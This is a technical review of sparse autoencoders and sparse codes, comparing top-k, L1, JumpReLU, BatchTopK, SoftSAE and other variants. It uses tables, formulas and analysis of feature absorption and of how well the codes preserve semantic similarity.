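A code with two active units may still capture roughly what a text is about. Guo and colleagues tested this on two collections of short requests. Banking77 sorts customer questions into 77 types, which they grouped into eight broader categories such as card management. MTOPIntent contains requests to a digital assistant, which they grouped into 11 domains such as alarms and music. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on codes with two active units or, for Matryoshka, on two dense numbers.

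| Method | Banking77, 77 types | Banking77, 8 groups | MTOPIntent, original types | MTOPIntent, 11 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 3.6 | 29.0 | 5.2 | 37.1 |
| CSR | 11.8 | 77.4 | 18.1 | 83.3 |
| CSRv2 | 17.0 | 88.4 | 23.5 | 93.2 |

Even CSR, which was trained without labels, sorts most requests into the right broad category while getting the exact type wrong about four times out of five or more. Guo and colleagues say that extreme sparsity does not degrade "semantic abstraction". Their figures don't quite support this, because CSRv2's accuracy on the broad categories rises to 94.4% and 97.6% with four active units, so using only two must lose something. They give no score for the dense embedding here.

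The scores for exact types are also suspiciously low. Guo and colleagues elsewhere report that CSRv2 with two active units averages 76.2% on ten classification tasks, including these two. If the table's figures were part of that average, the other eight tasks would have to average 90%, yet the dense embedding averages only 86% over all ten. The experiments must have differed in some way that Guo and colleagues do not describe. The comparison between broad and exact categories is still informative because all the numbers in the table come from the same test, but the scores for exact types deserve little weight on their own.

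Film reviews show another way for a code to support classification without keeping related items together. In a two-dimensional plot of CSR's codes, Guo and colleagues saw many small clusters around phrases such as "I really like" and "fail to". The codes nevertheless separated positive from negative reviews well, with an average precision of 92.8%, against 89.3% for two Matryoshka numbers. A classifier can assign every cluster of praise to the positive side, but a neighbour search that starts in one cluster does not know that the others are related to it. (Plots of this type can exaggerate clusters, so they are weak evidence of the fragments' size.)

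With one active unit, even the improved method, CSRv2, averages only 42.4 over the text tasks, 27.6 points below the dense embedding. With two units, the gap is only 11.7 points. At $k = 1$, similarity between codes is all or nothing, as it was in the earlier code with one topic per word. If a million documents were spread evenly over 16,384 units, each query would match about 61 documents equally well, with no way to rank them from their codes.

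Such a code is a clustering. In k-means, the standard clustering method, each cluster has a prototype and each item belongs to the nearest one. The spherical version gives every prototype $w_j$ a length of one. Since

$$\|x - w_j\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 1 - 2\,w_j^\top x,$$

the nearest prototype is the one with the highest score $w_j^\top x$, which is exactly the unit that top-1 selects. The prototypes are the dictionary. They can still be close to or far from each other, so the reconstructions preserve some similarity between clusters after the codes have lost it.

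Tepper and colleagues used this equivalence to explain a puzzle about BioHash, a trained version of fly hashing. They proved that its training solves the spherical k-means problem with one active unit per item, whereas searches use many. With 64 active units, they found that solving the training problem better made the search worse. Their variant, trained with ordinary spherical k-means, scored 51.4, 54.0 and 50.9 on handwritten digits at hash lengths of 16, 32 and 64. Untrained fly hashing scored lower, at 29.7, 35.0 and 39.6, but was still improving at the longest length. Learned clusters help greatly when few units are active, but they are not trained to work in large combinations. A method that used the same $k$ in training and search did not have this problem and scored 48.3, 49.6 and 50.6.

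### How evenly a code uses its units

Dead units are an extreme case of uneven use. Ramos and colleagues studied the milder cases, with 1,000 images of handwritten digits and codes of 1,024 units in which exactly 16 are active and have the value 1. Let $q_j$ be unit $j$'s share of all activations over the dataset. They measured evenness by the entropy

$$H = -\frac{\sum_j q_j \log q_j}{\log m},$$

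which is 1 if all $m$ units are active equally often. The quantity $m^H$ gives the number of equally busy units that would have the same entropy. For 1,024 units, a value of 0.9 corresponds to 512 units and 0.6 to only 64.

Ramos and colleagues call this measure sparsity and interpret their results as a trade-off between sparsity and preserving information. The name is misleading for readers interested in $k$. All their codes have 16 active units, so the experiment can't show what happens to neighbours when that number changes.

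Ramos and colleagues compared four methods. Competitive Sparse Codes has 16 groups of units, and each group receives one patch of the image, learns 64 typical patterns and activates the best match. The Gumbel autoencoder also activates one unit in each of 16 groups, but it learns by reconstructing the image, with an added term that encourages even use of the units. Random projections use the same groups without learning. Dictionary learning, the classic soft method, uses an L1 penalty during training, after which Ramos and colleagues kept the 16 largest values and set them to 1.

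Dictionary learning did worst of the trained methods on all of Ramos and colleagues' measures of similarity, and its kNN accuracy stayed below that of the raw pixels in every configuration. They attribute this to the cut, since the method had learned to reconstruct images from more units with graded values. This is plausible, but the cut both reduced the number of active units and discarded their sizes, and discarding sizes can lower performance by itself. In CSRv2, with 64 active units, storing only one bit per value lowered the classification score from 80.0 to 74.1 and the retrieval score from 47.9 to 40.3. The lack of groups is another possible cause, since dictionary learning was the only method in the comparison without them. Uneven use of the units is a less likely cause, because evenness was consistently high for dictionary learning, though below the maximum.

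For most methods, kNN accuracy increased as units were used more evenly, contrary to what Ramos and colleagues had expected. Competitive Sparse Codes with patches concentrated near the centre of the image gave the best results. It used its units almost perfectly evenly, and its accuracy consistently matched or exceeded that of raw pixels. But the Gumbel autoencoder's overlap differed most between same-class and different-class pairs when it used its units less evenly.

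These results can both be true because one measure averages overlap across a whole class, while the other depends only on each image's nearest neighbours. Suppose a code activates the same few units for every image of a four. Any two fours then overlap heavily, which raises the class average but leaves little to rank them by. If the code instead has separate units for different styles of four, the average overlap within the class falls, but each image's nearest neighbours may become more reliable. The findings are correlations across configurations that also differ in other respects, so they don't prove that evenness itself improved the neighbours.

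### Worse neighbours or another kind of similarity

In fly-hashing experiments, every changed neighbour counts as an error, but the codes that had higher kNN accuracy than raw pixels changed neighbours for the better. For the general meaning of sentences, however, very sparse codes fairly clearly make neighbours worse on the whole, as judged by human ratings. The dense embedding's correlation with the ratings is 84.1, while CSR's falls from 82.1 at $k = 64$ to 77.3 at $k = 16$ and 62.9 at $k = 2$.

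Codes from a language model's SAE can group texts by something other than topic. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* used an SAE trained on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with about 65,000 units, of which 121 on average are active on a token. It represented a whole text by taking each unit's highest value over all the tokens. The resulting code has many more active units than any single token's code, so it is not a few-unit code. For clustering, the paper measured the similarity of two texts as the number of units active in both divided by the number active in either.

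Nick and Lily had a language model write 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. An ordinary embedding from OpenAI grouped them mostly by topic. With the sparse autoencoder (SAE), Nick and Lily could choose units whose labels related to one of the four properties and cluster by that property alone. On solutions to school mathematics problems, the ordinary embedding grouped texts by what the problem was about, while the SAE codes grouped them by how the writer had set out the solution, even with all units included. A language model's judgments of the texts mostly matched the SAE's groups. In the ordinary embedding space, these groups were only slightly more compact than random ones.

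The search queries described properties such as tone or reasoning style, and a language model judged which texts matched. The SAE method generally equalled or beat several strong embedding models, and combining its ranking with one from an embedding usually did better than either alone. This suggests that the SAE's ranking contains information the embedding's lacks, and Nick and Lily confirm that the two methods tended to put different documents at the top. But the results depended on how many related units were pooled for a query, and the best setting varied between datasets.

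Choosing the relevant units did not always work. On two collections of tweets labeled for sentiment and emotion, neither the SAE codes nor the ordinary embedding produced clusters that matched the labels. Nick and Lily point out that their measure counts every unit equally, and that the SAE was not trained to make such counts reflect similarity. Their SAE has 537 units labeled "Offensive request from the user". Two offensive requests can activate different ones and appear to have nothing in common, as *sofa* and *couch* did earlier. How similar two texts look therefore depends partly on how finely the SAE divides a subject, and an SAE trained on other data would divide it differently.

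## Sparse autoencoders with soft and hard constraints compared

The first SAEs for language models used an L1 penalty, but most of the SAE codes in the search experiments came from top-k SAEs. Gao and colleagues made the main case for top-k in a comparison first released in 2024. Later studies have complicated that case by testing soft rules that don't shrink activations, SAEs that choose their own k for each input, and top-k SAEs with an added soft penalty.

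### From L1 to top-k

One advantage of top-k is that researchers choose the number of active units before training. With an L1 penalty, they choose λ and learn only after training how many units are active. Gao and colleagues could set k to 128 for a top-k SAE on GPT-2 small. For L1 SAEs, they trained with five values of λ and had to interpolate between the results to estimate the error at an L0 of exactly 128.

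Top-k also reconstructed activations more accurately than L1 at equal L0, and its lead grew with the size of the dictionary. The lead was larger still when Gao and colleagues ran the language model on the reconstructions and measured how well it predicted the next token. Even so, with the 16-million-unit SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

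Shrinkage explains only part of the difference. Refitting the values of the active units reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. L1 training must therefore also have produced a worse dictionary, a worse choice of active units, or both.

The comparison included two soft rules that avoid most of the shrinkage. Gated SAEs, which calculate separately whether a unit is active and how active it is, reconstructed about as well as top-k at equal L0. ProLU, a threshold rule much like JumpReLU, did worse. So a soft rule could come close to top-k in 2024, provided it did not shrink the surviving values.

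### How interpretable the units were

Gao and colleagues scored interpretability with several automatic tests. The first used 61 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a text is in German, and for each question they looked for the single unit that best predicted the answer. Top-k SAEs generally did better than L1 SAEs. But the test uses a unit's score before top-k selection, so a unit that predicts the concept may not be active when the concept is present.

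In another test, Gao and colleagues described each unit with short word patterns that can include wildcards. Recall is the share of the unit's activations that the patterns predict, and precision is the share of predicted activations that occur. At similar L0, top-k units had more than 1.5 times the recall of L1 units and slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that top-k units have fewer spurious weak activations.

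They also deleted one unit at a time and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed, over 16 positions. If $v$ is the list of changes, the effective number of scores affected is

$$\left(\frac{\|v\|_1}{\|v\|_2}\right)^2,$$

which is 4 for the list (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0). Deleting an SAE unit affected 10% to 14% of the scores by this measure, and deleting a coordinate of the original vector affected 60%.

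These three tests favour different values of k, so "more interpretable" has no single meaning even within one paper and one method. Word patterns generally describe units best when k is small and the dictionary is large. In the other two tests, results improved as k rose but got worse at k = 512, where k approaches the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's vectors and many units are active on a large share of tokens. All three tests measure single units, so they don't show whether related texts have similar codes.

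### Changing k after training

A top-k SAE works best near the k it was trained with. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, the reconstruction error kept falling slightly past the original value, then rose substantially. Training had never used the scores of the extra units, so including those units added noise. Training on the sum of the losses for $k$ and $4k$, as in CSR, mostly prevented the rise in error.

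An L1 SAE is more flexible in this respect. Training one with a weak penalty and then keeping only the k largest activations in each code sometimes worked better than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0.

If a researcher raises k in a trained top-k SAE and nearest neighbours become less related in meaning, the cause may be the mismatch with the k used in training rather than the larger number of active units. A fair test of how k affects semantic geometry needs a separately trained SAE for each value of k, or one trained for several values at once.

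### The fixed count and the unshrunk values

Separating the effect of the fixed count from that of the missing shrinkage requires a soft rule like JumpReLU at the same L0. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) included one among their baselines in *ClasSAE*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 units and a target L0 of about 380 on ImageNet photographs encoded as vectors by CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

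ClasSAE is an SAE trained with class labels. Alongside the dictionary, it learns a matrix that links units to classes, and an extra loss term encourages the units active on an image to be linked to that image's class. The last three rows of the table show ClasSAE with three sparsity rules. To measure accuracy, the researchers predicted each image's class by adding up the class links of its active units, with no separate classifier. For the SAEs trained without labels, they computed the links after training from how often each unit was active on each class.

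| SAE | Class labels used | L0 | Variance explained | Units ever active | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | no | 346 | 0.899 | 67% | 76.0% |
| JumpReLU | no | 383 | 0.986 | 58% | 67.8% |
| Top-k | no | 380 | 0.970 | 46% | 61.1% |
| BatchTopK | no | 381 | 0.973 | 71% | 0.2% |
| ClasSAE, L1 | yes | 444 | 0.864 | 100% | 79.9% |
| ClasSAE, hard BatchTopK | yes | 378 | 0.910 | 100% | 78.9% |
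| ClasSAE, soft-gradient BatchTopK | yes | 380 | 0.934 | 100% | 75.0% |

Without labels, top-k left 3.0% of the variance unexplained, L1 left 10.1% and JumpReLU left 1.4%. JumpReLU's count is free to vary and its L0 was within 1% of top-k's, so the fixed count can't explain why top-k beat L1 here. The L1 SAE had 9% fewer active units than top-k, but that difference is too small to triple the error. However, 380 active units is far more than usual, and the order could change at lower L0, since top-k beat the threshold rule in the 2024 comparison.

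The soft rules also lead in the accuracy column, with L1 first despite its poor reconstruction. Accuracy deserves less weight, because BatchTopK scored only 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, even though its units clearly carry class information. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests for this information by deleting the units most closely tied to one class and checking whether a classifier for that class gets worse while classifiers for other classes are unaffected. With 20 units deleted per class, BatchTopK scored 0.450 and top-k 0.423, against 0.428 for L1 and 0.102 for JumpReLU. The accuracy figures therefore partly reflect how well this way of reading the codes suits each SAE.

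The two BatchTopK variants of ClasSAE give a cleaner comparison because they compute the code by the same rule and their L0 differs by less than two units. The hard variant sends gradients only to the selected units, whereas the soft-gradient variant calculates the gradient from a smoothed selection, so units that were narrowly excluded also receive gradients. Smoothing raised the variance explained from 0.910 to 0.934 and lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 75.0%. The L1 variant had the best accuracy and the worst reconstruction, but it also had 17% more active units than the hard variant, so its accuracy is weak evidence for comparing soft and hard sparsity.

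Using labels made the SAEs less suitable for anyone who wants one unit per concept. With 20 units deleted, the three ClasSAE variants scored between 0.011 and 0.082 on TPP, far below ordinary BatchTopK. They outscored all the other SAEs only when 600 units were deleted. Stępień and colleagues explain that the ClasSAE variants use more units to represent a class.

Of these experiments, classifying images by their shared units comes closest to testing semantic geometry, because it works only if images of the same class activate overlapping sets of units. It does not test whether similar classes overlap more than dissimilar ones. In the ClasSAE variants, the labels created the overlap, so the overlap is not evidence that a sparse code preserves structure from the original vectors.

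### Inputs that need different numbers of units

Top-k allows the same number of active units for every image, which may be more than a photograph of a bird against the sky needs and too few for one of a crowded market. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their method and said it would be better to constrain only the average number of active units.

Some of Gao and colleagues' observations fit the complaint. Tokens late in a passage were harder to reconstruct than early ones, perhaps because the model has gathered more information by then. In their GPT-2 SAEs, the two most frequently active units tracked only a token's position in the text. These units were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, which left fewer places there for units that track meaning. Gao and colleagues suspect that top-k kept the two units from being active on even more tokens.

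BatchTopK lets the count vary, but an input gets more active units just because more of its scores are high, and those scores may be redundant. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, gave the decision to a small separate network, which predicts the number of units for each input:

$$\hat{k}(x) = k_{\max}\,\sigma(\text{MLP}(x)).$$

Here MLP is the small network, σ is a function that squeezes its output to between 0 and 1, and $k_{\max}$ is twice the target average $k$. With a target of 80, an input can thus have up to 160 active units. A penalty keeps the average near the target:

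$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\right).$$

This is close to zero when the average prediction is well below $k$ and rises almost linearly above $k$. β sets how sharp the bend is.

Ordinary top-k has no gradient with respect to k, so during most of training SoftSAE multiplies each value by a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to $\hat{k}$. Stępień and colleagues found that an SAE could get around this constraint by storing information in units with tiny weights, so they finish training with ordinary top-k at the rounded value of $\hat{k}$ and use the same rule afterwards. The sparsity constraint is therefore hard for any single input once the small network has set k, but soft across the dataset because k can vary between inputs.

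The predicted counts look sensible on CLIP's vectors. Images of a single object, often a bird, on a plain background got low counts, and images with several objects or printed text got high ones. Covering parts of a complex image with black rectangles lowered the count, but blurring those parts or filling them in with background lowered it more. The network seems to respond to sharp edges as well as content.

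If inputs differ a lot in how many units they need, moving active units from simple inputs to complex ones should reduce the error at the same average L0. In these experiments it hardly did. On CLIP's vectors with a target of 100, top-k explained 90.4% of the variance with 100 active units, and SoftSAE explained 90.6% with 104. Interpolating between top-k's results gives about 90.7% for 104 units, so SoftSAE did no better than top-k at the same L0.

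The next table gives results for SAEs with 16,384 units on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The scores for single units come from SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs. Absorption is the extent to which specific units take over cases that belong to a general unit, so lower is better. "Bias removal" measures how well deleting two units breaks a misleading association in a classifier, and TPP here deletes ten units. Higher is better for both. Matryoshka SAEs, in the last column, must also reconstruct the input from the first part of their dictionary alone, which encourages general units there.

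| Measure | Target k | Top-k | BatchTopK | SoftSAE | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual L0 | 20 | 20.0 | 19.5 | 18.0 | 19.5 |
| | 80 | 80.0 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| | 320 | 320.0 | 302.3 | 302.4 | 297.3 |
| Variance explained | 20 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.818 |
| | 80 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.869 |
| | 320 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.920 | 0.914 |
| Absorption | 20 | 0.255 | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.105 |
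| | 80 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.093 | 0.015 |
| | 320 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.029 | 0.110 |
| Bias removal | 20 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.107 | 0.178 |
| | 80 | 0.101 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.203 |
| | 320 | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| TPP | 20 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| | 80 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.065 |
| | 320 | 0.174 | 0.062 | 0.250 | 0.178 |

The SAEs' L0 values are only roughly equal, since every SAE except top-k ended up 2% to 10% below its target. BatchTopK matched or slightly exceeded top-k's reconstruction quality with fewer active units, which slightly favours a variable count. SoftSAE reconstructed less well than BatchTopK even where their L0 was almost the same, so learning k doesn't necessarily improve reconstruction. On this evidence, fixing the number of active units reduces reconstruction quality only a little.

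SoftSAE looks better on absorption, where it beat top-k at four of the five targets tested and BatchTopK at all five. Each setting has only one score, with no spread between training runs, so the small differences may be noise. Absorption depends more on the training objective and the value of k. At a target of 80, Matryoshka's absorption was about a sixth of SoftSAE's, and absorption fell steeply in all four SAEs as the target rose from 40 to 160.

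Absorption silences general units that related inputs would otherwise share. That last result therefore suggests that a very small k makes the codes of related inputs less similar under every rule in the table, although Stępień and colleagues did not measure distances between codes.

### A score for single units, and what happens to it as k falls

Image researchers often measure the quality of a unit with the monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced. It asks how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another. A separate vision model, DINOv2, supplies the similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$, and the score is an average over pairs, weighted by how strongly the unit responds to both:

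$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}.$$

The activations $\tilde{a}$ run from 0 to 1. (The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but a unit that is rarely active could then never reach the reported scores of 0.9 and more.)

Suppose a unit has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two pictures of parrots and 0.1 on a picture of a ruler. If the parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, the unit scores 0.75. If its activation on the ruler were 1, the unit would score 0.35. Unlike the word intrusion test, the score includes weak activations as well as the strongest.

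Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. They showed people the 16 images that most activated each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 questions, each decided by the majority of three answers, people chose the unit with the higher score 79% of the time, with all sizes of score difference weighted equally. Agreement was 55.7%, barely above chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

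Pach and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with the BatchTopK rule on CLIP's vectors and changed only the average number of active units (L0), setting it to 1, 10, 20 or 50. The units became more monosemantic overall as L0 fell, but reconstruction became much worse, with explained variance falling from 74.9% at 50 active units to 66.8% at 20 and 31.3% at 1. Pach and colleagues chose 20 as a compromise. Because nothing else changed, the results are good evidence that lower L0 by itself raises the monosemanticity score.

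The score can rise while the code's semantic structure gets worse. Suppose an SAE replaces its unit for dogs with separate units for poodles, beagles and terriers. The score goes up because each new unit responds to a more uniform set of images. But a poodle and a beagle now share no unit, so in the code they are as far apart as a poodle and a teapot. The score doesn't reflect this loss because it is calculated for one unit at a time, using distances in DINOv2's space rather than distances in the code.

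### Adding a soft penalty to top-k

Top-k training leaves the scores of the units it doesn't select almost free. They don't affect the reconstruction, so nothing stops a unit from scoring just below the cut on thousands of unrelated images. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, tested two penalties on the scores before selection. Let $a_i$ be a unit's score with negative values set to zero, $S$ the $k$ units selected for the current input, and $A$ all the units selected for at least one input in the batch. The off-support penalty is

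$$R_1 = \sum_{i \in A,\; i \notin S} a_i,$$

an L1 penalty on the units that lost. It doesn't act on the selected values, so it avoids the usual shrinkage. The ratio penalty is

$$R_2 = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in A} a_i^2}},$$

whose square is the effective number of active units, by the same formula that Gao and colleagues used for the effects of deleting a unit. Scaling all the scores up or down leaves it unchanged, so training can reduce it only by concentrating activity in fewer units. Both penalties skip units outside $A$, because a unit that nothing in the batch selects would have no gradient to oppose the penalty and could die.

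Jacquier and colleagues used vectors from CLIP and SigLIP2, which both learn from captions, and from a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images. The SAEs had 8,192 units. Each cell of the table gives the results for plain top-k, top-k with the off-support penalty, and top-k with the ratio penalty, in that order. All results are for k = 64 and are averaged over three training runs.

| Vectors and images | Variance explained | Mean monosemanticity | Dead units |
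|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.824 / 0.824 / 0.826 | 0.464 / 0.505 / 0.483 | 4 / 1 / 12 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.758 / 0.759 / 0.767 | 0.386 / 0.424 / 0.401 | 2 / 1 / 10 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.827 / 0.828 / 0.830 | 0.576 / 0.591 / 0.575 | 200 / 158 / 238 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.752 / 0.753 / 0.759 | 0.519 / 0.545 / 0.522 | 140 / 83 / 254 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.808 / 0.810 / 0.824 | 0.239 / 0.309 / 0.289 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
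| ViT, Open Images | 0.704 / 0.706 / 0.720 | 0.129 / 0.217 / 0.195 | 0 / 0 / 1 |

Neither penalty worsened reconstruction, and the ratio penalty improved it slightly. The off-support penalty raised monosemanticity in all six rows and tended to reduce the number of dead units, whereas the ratio penalty tended to increase it. All three methods use the same k, so the comparison is fair in terms of L0, except that the ratio penalty might leave some inputs with fewer than k positive scores.

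The gains for CLIP and SigLIP2 are between zero and 0.04, and in the user study people could barely see differences of that size between two units. Jacquier and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty by its monosemanticity on a validation set, as long as reconstruction didn't suffer, so some improvement in this score was to be expected. Class purity, the share of a unit's activating images that belong to the most common class among them, is a more independent check. On the ViT's vectors at k = 32, it rose from 0.244 to 0.384 with the off-support penalty and to 0.310 with the ratio penalty. For SigLIP2, it rose from 0.285 to 0.310 with the off-support penalty and to 0.286 with the ratio penalty.

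With plain top-k, raising k from 32 to 128 had the usual effect of lowering monosemanticity. It did so for every combination of vectors and images, from 0.346 to 0.155 in the worst case. The off-support penalty offset much of this loss. In five of the six combinations, an SAE with the penalty and k = 64 was more monosemantic than plain top-k with k = 32, and it explained more of the variance. Someone who lowers k only to get more monosemantic units might therefore do better to keep the larger k and add the penalty.

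This might help the geometry of the codes too. Top-k codes jump when scores are nearly tied at the cut, and pushing the losing scores towards zero should widen the gap there. This is a guess, because Jacquier and colleagues evaluated reconstruction, single units and small classifiers but not the distances between codes. They do report that the ratio penalty makes reconstruction less sensitive to changes in k after training, which addresses the weakness Gao and colleagues found.

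### When a fixed count is useful

The case for fixing the number of active units is stronger when the task is to detect unfamiliar inputs. An image classifier trained on ImageNet gives every picture one of its 1,000 labels, even if the picture shows something it has never seen. Oh and colleagues tried to detect such pictures from their sparse codes. They argue that an L1 SAE may respond to an unfamiliar picture with weak activity in many units, which hides the pattern they want to compare, whereas a top-k SAE always produces only a few active units.

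They trained a top-k SAE on the summary vectors of a vision transformer and recorded the average code of each class. Unfamiliar pictures tended to activate the typical units of the class that the classifier wrongly chose, but more weakly and more evenly than real members did. To measure the second difference, they take the class's $L$ strongest units, scale their values to add up to one, and compare the picture's profile $P$ with the class average $Q$:

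$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

If the class profile is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a picture with the same proportions scores 0 and one that activates all three units equally scores 0.07. The scaling discards overall strength, so a picture that activates the right units in the right proportions at half the normal strength also scores 0. Oh and colleagues report strong results on one standard measure of false alarms and competitive results on another. Their analysis of activation patterns covers only the top-k SAE, so it is evidence that top-k codes are useful, but not that they are better than L1 codes.

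Unlike the other studies, this one looked directly at relations between classes. For each class, Oh and colleagues took the 5% of units with the highest average activation. They then measured the overlap between each pair of classes as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was near zero for almost all pairs, though slightly higher for related classes such as breeds of cat. Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.026, so most pairs of classes share at most slightly more units than expected by chance.

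Oh and colleagues count this separation as a success, and it does help with spotting unfamiliar pictures, because a picture that mixes the units of several classes stands out. The result is mixed for semantic geometry. Cats remain near other cats, but when classes barely overlap, cats can't be much closer to dogs than to teapots. It is unclear how much of this flattening comes from top-k, since training a classifier also pushes classes apart and there are no comparable overlap figures for the dense vectors or for an L1 SAE.

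## Experiments in which the true features are known

Inspecting the inputs that activate a unit most shows whether they have something in common, but not whether the unit is inactive on other inputs where it should be active. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal such gaps either, because another unit may supply the missing part. To find them, researchers need to know in advance which features each input contains. Some build artificial inputs from features they choose, while others test a language model on an easily checked property, such as the first letter of a word. Both kinds of experiment have shown that a code can seem easy to interpret but represent the features incorrectly.

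### How absorption saves an active unit

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used both methods to study feature absorption. Suppose a language model represents the word *short* as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, $f_1$ for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for the word itself. Other words contain $f_1$ too, but $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. An SAE with one unit for each direction needs both units active to reconstruct *short*. It needs only one if the *short* unit's direction becomes $f_1 + f_2$ and the "starts with S" unit stays inactive on that word.

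Suppose that 25% of inputs start with S, including 5% that are the word *short*. Without absorption, a unit for "starts with S" and a unit for *short* together add 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 to the average number of active units. With absorption they add only 0.25, and the reconstructions are equally good. An objective that penalises activity therefore favours absorption, even though the general unit then represents "starts with S, except *short*".

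Chanin and colleagues also prove that an L1 penalty pushes an SAE towards this solution gradually. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The general unit computes its score with $f_1 - \delta f_2$, and the specific unit has the dictionary direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$. On *short*, the two units have the values $1 - \delta$ and 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

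which is correct for every $\delta$. The L1 cost on *short* is $2 - \delta$, and it keeps falling until absorption is complete. The proof lets the specific direction grow longer than one. If training holds its length at one, as is usual, the cost falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, which is still a saving.

A top-k SAE has no sparsity penalty for absorption to lower, but absorption frees one of the $k$ active latents to represent another feature. This improves the reconstruction only if some inputs have more than $k$ features. If $k$ is large enough, absorption doesn't improve a top-k SAE's reconstruction, whereas an L1 penalty of any strength favours absorption.

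The toy model had four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an L1 SAE with four units. When the features occurred independently, each unit matched one of them exactly. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for those two and still represented the others correctly.

Absorption was only partial in some variants. When the strength of the general feature varied, its unit stayed weakly active alongside the specific feature's unit, with a value of 0.22 where both features had a strength of 1. It became inactive when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. A milder form of absorption appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

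A BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$ also showed absorption on data with 12 features. The stated probabilities imply an average of 2.14 features per input, so $k$ was slightly too small. A hard rule should favour absorption in that case.

### First letters in a language model

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. To measure what the model represents, they trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that reads the dense activation. They then looked for matching units in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs.

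One SAE, with about 16,000 units and an L0 of 59, had a unit that seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, but it did not activate on *short*, even though both the probe and the model correctly identified the word's first letter. A unit for the word *short* was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main unit's, but its activation was about five times as strong as the main unit's usually was, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main unit usually did. Setting the *short* unit to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had almost no effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the unit. This is good evidence that the *short* unit supplied the first-letter information for this word in place of the main unit.

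They then counted such cases across hundreds of SAEs, including a case only if the probe was right, all the main units for the letter were inactive, and a single other unit had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. It rose as L0 fell, and it was higher in SAEs with about 65,000 units than in those with 16,000. A larger dictionary has room for more word-specific units, each of which can absorb part of a general one.

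The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several units absorb a feature together. It also covers only the first 18 layers, because in later layers the model has already moved the information to another token. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in L1 and top-k SAEs trained on Llama 3.2 1B, but they trained too few of these to rank the rules.

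At low L0, the letter units were rarely active on wrong words but missed many right ones. Raising L0 reduced the misses but made the units active on more wrong words. No unit did as well as the probe. The best compromise between the two errors was at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and it differed between letters.

Gaps of this kind matter most when someone wants to use a unit to detect a problem. Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deceptive behaviour as examples. A unit that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on the kind of deception for which the SAE has a more specific unit, and examining its strongest activations would not reveal the failure.

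### Where the shared meaning goes

Absorption stops items with a general property in common from sharing a unit. Suppose *cello* is the sum of an "instrument" direction and a direction of its own, *oboe* is built the same way, and all three directions are perpendicular. The table gives the cosine similarities with and without full absorption.

| | Codes of *cello* and *oboe* | Reconstructions of *cello* and *oboe* | Dictionary directions of the two specific units |
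|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full absorption | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The relation between the words is lost from the codes but remains in the reconstructions, and it now appears in the dictionary too. A search among the codes would no longer find *oboe* near *cello*. It would not even find a rare instrument like the shawm near *cello* if the SAE has no unit for the shawm and represents it by the "instrument" unit alone, because the similarity between the two codes falls from 0.71 to 0.

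Real inputs have other features too, so related items may still share some units. But absorption could help explain why image classes shared so few units in the top-k SAE that Oh and colleagues studied. Nobody has measured how much of that separation comes from absorption.

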